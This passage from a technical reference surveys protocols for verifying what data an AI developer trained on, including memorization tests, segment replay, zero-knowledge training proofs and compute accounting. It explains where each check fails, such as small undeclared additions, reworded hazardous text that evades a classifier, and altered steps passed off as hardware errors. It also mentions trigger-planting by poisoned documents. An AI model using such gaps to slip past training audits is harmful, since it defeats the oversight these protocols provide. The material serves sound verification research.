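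The formula hashes a flat list, so recomputing the seed for the Deep Ignorance kept set would require all 12 GB of document hashes. Choi and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a Merkle tree may be better, because the developer could then reveal only the documents needed for a check. The root published for the hazard audit could be used here too. An auditor with only the root and r could work out the starting weights and the order in which the run should have used each numbered position.

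A developer that trains on several datasets in turn can compute a new seed for each, so the annealing mixture in Deep Ignorance would get its own seed. The claim that nobody can find another starting point leading to the same final weights is less well established than the security of the hash function. Choi and colleagues support it with an informal argument and leave its exact assumptions to later work. The seed also doesn't stop a developer from mixing undeclared text in with the declared documents.

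### The memorization test

A model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as

memorization = average loss on held-out documents − loss on this document.

The developer holds out the last documents in the seeded order from training. A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints. For an honest transcript, memorization of each segment's documents peaks at the checkpoint saved right after that segment.

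The auditor can check the declared order by sampling documents from a segment and counting how many became more memorized during that segment than the median training document. If the declared order is false, about half should exceed the median by chance. By this report's calculation, 65 or more out of 100 would then do so less than 0.2 percent of the time.

A similar comparison gives an upper bound on how much declared data the developer skipped. The cutoff is the memorization gain that 10 percent of held-out documents fall below. If only 2 percent of a segment's documents fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 percent, of the segment.

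The test takes about 1.3 percent of the compute used for training. The auditor computes losses for four samples per segment, each equal to 1 percent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of training on the same text (4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%).

### Re-running a segment

The auditor can check a segment more reliably by loading its starting checkpoint, training on the data declared for that segment, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. Rounding errors prevent an exact match, so the auditor accepts any difference that is small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

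Re-running a segment of training takes far more compute than testing memorization. If a run has 18 segments, re-running each one takes 5.6 percent of the original training compute. Choi and colleagues therefore choose segments to re-run by looking for an unusually large change in the weights, a jump in the held-out loss or a failed memorization test, which all take little compute to check. They also re-run some segments at random.

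### What the tests caught

The main experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of three EleutherAI Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose training data order is public.

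The tests exposed several kinds of false transcript. When the researchers joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join, and memorization of the earlier documents stopped abruptly. Checkpoints they had calculated instead of trained failed the memorization test. That test also distinguished complete segments from those in which they had skipped as little as 5 percent of the data, although it did not give a tight bound for the smallest of the three Pythia models. Memorization was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

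The memorization test cannot detect undeclared extra data, because the auditor cannot measure the loss on documents it has never seen. The researchers added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent more computer code to a single GPT-2 segment, and the test detected neither addition. But the weights changed more than usual in the altered segment, and re-running that segment revealed the addition. On the smallest Pythia model, re-running revealed an addition of one thirty-second of a segment's data.

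The auditor still has to re-run a segment that contains the extra data. If that data is spread through most of the training, a few random segments will probably include some of it. If a large amount is concentrated in a few segments, the auditor can use the change in the weights to identify them. Choi and colleagues state that their defenses would not detect a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments, and conclude that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

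### Why small additions matter for hazardous text

The tests are best suited to catching a developer that published a filtered corpus and trained on the unfiltered one. In Deep Ignorance, the removed documents would have added about 9 percent to the text of a typical segment, more than the 5 percent of code that was detected in GPT-2. Every segment would contain some of the added text, so none would stand out, but re-running almost any of them should reveal the extra text.

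Truly dangerous text takes up much less space. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the hazardous documents in the unfiltered Deep Ignorance corpus would contain about 50 million tokens. Each step of the first training stage used about 4.2 million tokens, so together these documents would fill only 12 of its 119,209 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would divide the run into 120 segments. An auditor who re-ran ten at random would have an 8 percent chance of including a particular segment, and would have to re-run 114 for a 95 percent chance. Even less text may matter, since the 250 planted documents that taught models a trigger phrase contained about one-sixtieth as many tokens as the 5 percent of code added to GPT-2.

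A hazard auditor has one advantage over Choi and colleagues, because the developer has committed to the removed set. The auditor could measure memorization of removed documents at every checkpoint and look for sudden gains. No known study has tried this. It would work only for a large group of documents, because the evidence from any one is too weak. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that tests on a finished model cannot reliably confirm or refute that the developer used a specific record, and they give this as a reason to require commitments before training. Measuring memorization of removed documents would also miss hazardous text that never passed through the declared corpus.

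The protocol does not cover reinforcement learning. The model's own attempts at tasks become training data, and because they do not exist when training starts, the developer cannot hash them into a seed. Without the seed, the auditor loses its protection against a transcript worked out backward. This matters for claims like Moonshot's about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which partly concerned reinforcement learning. The mid-training text could have its own seed, because a developer assembles it beforehand.

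The auditor also needs the data, weights, code and hardware to reproduce a segment. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computing cluster that both parties trust and that has no outside connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement between countries, in which a data center operator gives the full transcript to a mutually trusted data center that re-runs parts of it.

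### SciCheck: replaying randomly drawn segments

Several protocols published in 2026 rely on replay instead of memorization. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents one for scientists who need to verify each other's models. The trainer publishes a complete plan of the run, then divides the run into segments of 50 steps. After each epoch, the trainer publishes a Merkle root over that epoch's checkpoints and lists of data batches. The verifier replays ten segments, chosen using random numbers generated after the commitment.

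If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier replays k of them, the probability of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

The arithmetic is the same for segments as for documents. Ten clean segments show, with 95 percent confidence, only that at most about 26 percent of the run was false.

Nguyen and colleagues tested small networks, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, that classified images, classified particle-physics data, or reconstructed handwritten digits. Some simulated cheaters skipped part of the training and made up the records for that part.

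| Invented share of the run | Most that should pass, by the formula | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent comes from the image classifier and mostly reflects bad luck in the draws. One of its runs, however, passed because the verifier replayed a segment that the cheater had partly computed, and the difference fell within the tolerance. The tolerance has to be loose because graphics processors do not repeat that network's calculations exactly. The verifier also checked statistics about the run, but these did not distinguish invented records from honest ones.

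The protocol caught every run in which the cheater had corrupted at least 10 percent of the training examples, because corruption on that scale affected every segment. It would usually miss a single altered segment, since the chance of drawing it was between 1.5 and 12 percent. The researchers expect replay to expose undeclared data but did not test that directly. They had not built the public ledger for the commitments.

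The formula holds only if the draw stays secret until the trainer has committed the whole run, as in NoCherry. Waiting until the end to draw would force the trainer to keep every checkpoint, which takes 5 to 17 times as much storage as keeping one epoch at a time. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding on each segment separately with a fixed probability, so that earlier draws don't help the trainer predict later ones. The protocol must also require each segment to start from the weights where the previous one ended, and the last to end in the submitted model. Without this requirement, the replayed segments could come from a different run.

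### OVIG: telling rounding errors from cheating

*OVIG* addresses how closely a replay must match the original training. A customer publishes a starting model, a dataset and training rules, and pays an outside provider to do the training. The provider commits its checkpoints to a Merkle root, and a committee replays randomly drawn intervals. The committee compares gradients, the directions in which the model would change next, because small differences are clearer there than in the weights. The tolerance is based on how much gradients differed in earlier honest training runs on a range of processors.

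The experiments used ten types of graphics processor and four models, the largest a language model with 4 billion parameters. In runs with unchanged settings, the check rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest intervals. It caught every simulated shortcut, including leaving out a tenth of each batch. Replacing a token in the language model's input produced differences hundreds of times larger than the tolerance. Small changes to the data can therefore be visible if the committee replays the right interval.

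The researchers also simulated a provider that steered the language model toward chosen wrong answers as strongly as each check allowed. With no check, the steering worked 86 percent of the time. A version of the memorization test, without the re-running that Choi and colleagues combine with it, did not reduce this rate. Comparing weights blocked the steering when the committee replayed one step at a time but never blocked it over 2,000 steps. With OVIG's gradient check, the steering never succeeded.

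The researchers estimated costs for a modeled fine-tuning run of a million steps that updated about 25 million of the model's parameters. Replaying 5 percent of the intervals with a five-member committee would add 14.3 percent to the computation. A single altered interval would go undetected 95 percent of the time, so OVIG also takes a deposit from the provider and keeps part of it if the replay fails. By this reference's calculation from the protocol's payment formula, the penalty would have to be about 21 times what the provider could gain by altering one interval, before allowing for the fee it would also lose. A penalty that large could be workable for a small fine-tuning job, but probably not for a company with billions at stake.

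OVIG covers only outsourced training after pretraining, and it assumes the customer is honest about the dataset. In a hazard audit, however, the party that declares the dataset is the one under suspicion. The protocol also takes the starting model as given, so using it to audit Kimi K3.1 Pro would leave the pretraining of Kimi K3 unchecked.

### Recording every step

Both protocols check only the ends of segments or intervals. *Training Witnesses* describes a system that records every update to the weights, together with hashes of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after each update must match the one before the next, so a developer cannot insert an unrecorded update between two recorded ones. During the run, a sealed program replays a random sample of about 1 percent of updates. On models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this added at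 most 19 percent to training time.

In tests, the system almost always detected undeclared text spread evenly through a run when the amount was one that earlier studies had found sufficient to plant a trigger. The memorization test from 2023 did not reliably detect such additions. By this reference's calculation, checking a random 1 percent of updates catches at least one of 250 altered updates about 92 percent of the time, but catches a single altered update only 1 percent of the time. The rolling hashes of the data would also let an auditor search for passages from removed documents. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the sealed program, which runs on the developer's own machines.

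Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the tolerance instead. They pretrained a model with 1.61 billion parameters using software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different kinds of processor. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so anyone can re-run a step on an ordinary computer and compare the hashes. Re-running a step should reveal any change to its data. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary software, and the model trails others of its size because the researchers could afford only 400 billion tokens.

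The last column of the table is this reference's own calculation, except for SciCheck.

| Protocol | Largest model tested | Extra cost | Chance of checking one particular altered segment or step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 1.3%, plus re-running | 5.6% for each GPT-2 segment re-run at random |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining | 1.5–12% |
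| *OVIG* | 4 billion, fine-tuning only | 14.3% | 5% |
| *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion | up to 19% more time | 1% |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion | about 5 times slower | depends on how many steps volunteers re-run |

Proving every step cryptographically would avoid both sampling and tolerances. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training as still limited to early measurements and prototypes. In one design it covers, ZkAudit, the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that it is correct. For example, an auditor could learn how many kept documents contain two or more terms from a blocklist without reading any of them. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proofs. According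 to *Training Witnesses*, one recent system takes just under a second to prove one update of a network with 10 million parameters, and the Deep Ignorance models are 690 times larger.

Even a complete proof would apply only to one set of weights. For an open-weight model, anyone can hash the downloaded file and compare it with the last checkpoint in the transcript. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could run different weights from the verified ones. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the deployed model's responses to unusual inputs with those of the verified weights, but this requires someone outside the company to hold a copy of those weights.

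## A 2026 proposal to tie the dataset root to the training cluster

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that a developer prove only a few training steps, picked at random by an auditor, because proving every step of a large run would take far too long. The developer commits to a dataset root before training. The auditor can later demand proof that a particular step used data under that root and that the developer's computers ran the step. When the paper was published, its authors had made some timing measurements but had not built the system. The paper is mainly for governments that regulate models by the computation used to train them, and it discusses data filters in only a few lines.

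The proofs would be zero-knowledge, like those in verifiable fine-tuning. The developer would write each computation as a set of equations and convince the auditor that it knows values satisfying all of them, without revealing the values.

### One hash before training

Before training, the developer publishes a single hash:

h = H(H(A) ‖ R(D) ‖ R(W₀))

A is a specification of the training procedure, R(D) is the Merkle root of the dataset, and R(W₀) is the Merkle root of the starting weights. The specification lists the model's layers, number formats, batch size and the seed used to shuffle the data. The auditor sees only the specification's hash, so the model's design stays secret.

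On its own, h records only what the developer intends to do. To tie it to real computers, the auditor waits until h is public and then sends a list of random positions in the dataset. The developer runs one full training step on the data at those positions, then proves that each item sits at its position under R(D) and that the step followed the specification. In the four-document toy tree, the developer would prove that it knows a document in the third position and two sibling hashes that lead to the root, 23, without revealing their values (340, 286 and 697) to the auditor.

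The items would have to be the token sequences that the training code reads. If the tree held whole documents instead, the developer would also have to prove how it cut them into sequences.

The design checks these paths with the Poseidon hash, which takes about a hundredth as much computation as SHA-256 to verify inside a proof. If the developer published a SHA-256 root for the hazard audit and a Poseidon root for the training proof, nothing would show that both covered the same data, which is the weakness in Sharma's protocol. The developer could avoid this by using the SHA-256 root for both. By this reference's calculation, that would add about a hundredth of a percent to the computation needed to prove a full step on 2,048 sequences, because most of that computation goes to the step's arithmetic.

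### Challenges during training

At every step, the developer computes Merkle roots over six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model and adds them to a hash chain. Each entry's hash also covers the previous entry, so the developer cannot later change an old entry unnoticed.

All these roots come from the developer, which could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The auditor therefore installs taps on the cables between the machines in the training cluster. The machines exchange results at every training step, and the taps hash this traffic. If the developer secretly trained on other documents, the traffic would not match what the declared data should have produced. A weaker version needs no new equipment because the developer's own network cards hash the traffic using signed software.

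The auditor also picks a secret random seed before training and publishes a commitment to it. The auditor reveals the seed only after the developer's chain is complete, and the seed then determines which steps the developer must prove. A public randomness beacon could replace the auditor's seed.

For each selected step, the developer reloads the weights from that point and runs the step again. The full proof covers these links:

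1. The batch contains the items that the shuffling seed calls for, and they sit under R(D).
2. Each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights, and becomes the next layer's input.
3. The results sent between machines match the hashes from the taps.
4. The updated weights match the next root in the chain.

Proving every multiplication in a step would take far too much computation. Freivalds' algorithm, a standard check for matrix products, multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers and compares the answers. It fails here because processors round after each addition, so even a correct product can give two slightly different answers. The auditor instead picks 4,605 random entries from each large matrix product, and the proof recomputes only those. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99^4,605, or about one in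 10²⁰.

Earlier proof systems converted a model's arithmetic to exact integers, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the processors did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the processors' rounded arithmetic.

Storage is a problem because a step that the developer cannot open counts as a failure, as an unopened document does. The researchers base their estimates on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up about 810 GB. Saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes, so the developer would have to either answer challenges before deleting old copies or recompute old steps exactly from saved checkpoints.

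### How much undeclared text the challenges would catch

A developer that wanted to train on removed documents could run extra steps or add the documents to declared steps. Extra steps on the same cluster are easy to notice when every step sends traffic between machines, because the taps count the exchanges and the auditor compares that count with the number of steps in the chain.

For documents slipped into declared steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the chance of detection as

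P = 1 − α^(−Q),

where α is the amount of data used divided by the amount declared, and Q is the number of random inputs that the auditor has the developer open. The first three rows of the table are their figures, and the last two are this reference's own.

| Undeclared text | Share of all training data | Openings for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the declared data | 90% | 2 |
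| As much as the declared data | 50% | 7 |
| A tenth of the declared data | 9.1% | 49 |
| Everything the strong Deep Ignorance filter removed | 8.4% | 53 |
| One document in 10,000 | 0.01% | about 46,000 |

As with replay, the auditor would easily catch training on the whole unfiltered corpus but would struggle to detect a small amount of the most dangerous text.

The formula also holds only if the developer commits to the inputs it really used. A more careful cheat would commit to a clean batch for the altered step, and the mismatch would appear elsewhere, such as in the weight update or the traffic. The auditor would not know where to look, so it would have to check the whole step. The researchers estimate that proving a full step of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $14,000. They expect claims about data content to need about 500 random challenges, which would cost $7 million at that price.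 If ten of a run's 100,000 steps were altered, 500 full-step proofs would have about a 5 percent chance of including one. A 99 percent chance would take about 37,000 proofs and cost more than $500 million, five times the assumed cost of training the model.

### Attesting to a hazard filter

The developer could also commit to claims about the data, such as that a public classifier flags less than a stated share of the dataset, by adding the hash of a file of those claims to h. To check this example, the auditor would draw random positions under R(D), and the developer would prove for each one that the item is in the dataset and whether the classifier flags it. The auditor would learn how many of the sampled items were flagged without reading any of them, which would answer many of the privacy, copyright and safety objections to opening documents.

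The result would be only as reliable as the classifier, and the developer's own filter would be useless. If the classifier were public, a dishonest developer could reword hazardous pages until they passed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call hiding such material in the committed dataset "semantic smuggling", and their proofs would not detect it.

To get from the sample to the whole dataset, they suggest Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a fixed range. At 95 percent confidence it gives

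true share ≤ sample share + √(2.996 / 2n).

Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare hazards. By this reference's calculation, if 3,000 draws produced no flags, it would bound the flagged share at 2.2 percent, while the rule of three would give 0.1 percent. Reaching 0.1 percent with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 million draws. The exact binomial interval would need only 3,000 and would be just as rigorous.

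Proving the classifier's outputs would probably not take too long. An earlier system, zkLLM, can prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, 3,000 documents would take about a month on one machine. A classifier small enough to run over a whole corpus should be faster, and a keyword list like the Deep Ignorance blocklist would need no neural-network arithmetic.

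### The estimated cost

The researchers estimate the cost of verifying a run at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, assuming a training budget of $100 million.

| Cost | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | Timed on a model with 7 billion parameters |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million | Projected from an early version of the software |
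| Proofs for a mix of about 10,600 challenges | about $326,000 | Calculated from assumed proving speeds |

Together these come to between 2 and 10 percent of the training budget. Most of this comes from making training repeatable. Forcing eight processors to add numbers in a fixed order slowed training by 1.6 percent on sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 percent on sequences of 8,192, so the slowdown would probably be greater on longer sequences. Unlike the much slower software behind OPEN-1B, this method assumes the developer repeats each step on the same kind of processor.

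That timing also left out a common way of running large models, in which the processors inside one machine share the work of each layer. Making this repeatable with current software could make each step take 6 to 10 percent longer. The researchers expect custom software to remove most of the added time.

The proposal compares its estimate with one it attributes to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), that existing proof systems would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The two figures measure different things, because the new design would prove only a small part of the run. Checking a sample of entries makes the proof of one step roughly 100,000 times smaller. Even so, proving all 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The cost falls to a third of a percent of that budget only because the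 auditor checks few steps, and most of those only in part.

The researchers acknowledge that their assumed proving speed may also be optimistic. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips, but this depends on coordinated work on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to change each weight. Nobody has done this for a complete language model in the arithmetic that processors use, and the researchers write that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

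### What the design leaves out

The design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion per token. The data determine which parameters a mixture of experts uses, so the specification cannot fix the calculation in advance.

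The design also does not cover reinforcement learning, and neither did that of Choi and colleagues. The researchers suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics and code. The developer would commit to the random seeds behind the model's attempts, and the auditor could check that the committed model produced those attempts. Training runs spread over several data centers would also need an extension.

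The taps capture only traffic between machines, not what processors exchange inside one, so they would miss a job small enough to run on a single machine. Matching the hashed traffic to the developer's records is also unsolved, because the communication software splits and partly adds up the numbers before sending them, in a format that can change with its settings.

Hardware errors also complicate the audit. The researchers estimate that a run of this size would have 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a processor returns a wrong number without warning. An auditor could not tell such an error from deliberate tampering, so a dishonest developer might pass off altered steps as faults.

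### Systems that already work

Working proof systems handle much smaller jobs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes one that proved a single training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. By November 2026, the largest examples in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) were fine-tuning jobs. VeriLoRA proves training steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but the training updates only a small add-on to the model. Each step takes two to four minutes to prove on one processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. VeriDP, which proves that training followed a privacy rule, has handled models with up to 11.2 million parameters.

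The fine-tuning protocol of Akgül and colleagues also ties every batch to the dataset root. In one version, the auditor uses a public seed to recompute which examples each step should have used. In the other, the developer keeps the positions secret and proves only that each example belongs to the committed dataset. Each proof links the model's state before a step to its state after it, and the developer combines the proofs into a single short one for the whole run. Since the combined proof covers every step, detecting an altered step doesn't depend on sampling it.

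ZkAudit lets auditors choose their questions after training, so they could ask about a hazard that nobody had thought of earlier. Confidential-PROFITT, another system in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, proves without revealing the data that a decision tree was trained under fairness rules. A claim that training followed a rule against hazardous documents would be similar, but language models are far larger than decision trees.

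### A second run or later fine-tuning

Even if every step passes verification, the proof covers only one run on one cluster. The developer could train another model elsewhere on the unfiltered corpus, or fine-tune the verified model on the removed documents.

For an open-weight model, outsiders could compare the downloaded file with the last weight root from pretraining. This comparison would fail even for an honest developer, because companies nearly always train a model further after pretraining. Each later stage would need its own commitment to its data, starting from the previous stage's weights. An undeclared stage would then cause a mismatch between the final root and the released file. Systems like VeriLoRA suggest that proofs of training could come first for small fine-tuning stages.

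If the company keeps its model private, outsiders cannot make this comparison and would have to look for the undeclared computing instead. Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would follow random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction to check that nobody had assembled a hidden cluster. For known clusters, they would use compute accounting, which tests whether the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing that took place.

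Power meters could show how many hours the chips were running. The formula for one version is

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (a chip's top speed × assumed efficiency).

Suppose a cluster ran for 100,000 chip-hours, and the auditor assumes that a good engineering team gets 50 percent of a chip's top speed. The developer declares a job that would fill all 100,000 hours at that rate. If its engineers reached 60 percent, the job took about 83,000 hours and left 17,000 for something else. If an honest developer reached only 40 percent, the auditor would expect its job to take 80,000 hours, and the developer would seem to be hiding the other 20,000. Real efficiency ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job and the hardware. Text that made up one ten-thousandth of a training run would need only about 10 of the 100,000 hours, far less than this margin of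 error.

The auditor must also check that the declared jobs are genuine by re-running random parts of them in a data center that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the auditor supplies and runs the computers, while the developer guards the building's communications and limits what information can leave. This would let the auditor test confidential data and code without taking copies away. *Training Witnesses* and the other replay protocols could supply the records for such checks.

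*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes another way to limit hidden training. Inspectors could restrict the data flowing in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still fine-tune a model by itself or answer users' questions, which needs little outside traffic, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the report, estimate that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research before anyone can use them.

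All these remedies target large projects. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They write that a rule covering 90 percent of a leading model's training data would fall within their scope, but a rule covering all of it might not, because a developer could break it with a small amount of computing. A rule requiring a hazard filter has the same problem, since a developer could undo the filter with one small round of fine-tuning.

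Employees might notice violations that meters can't detect. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, and point out that Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3. These programs need no new technology, so a government could start them before any of the proof systems are ready. They work best when a violation involves many people, but a fine-tuning job might need only one or two.
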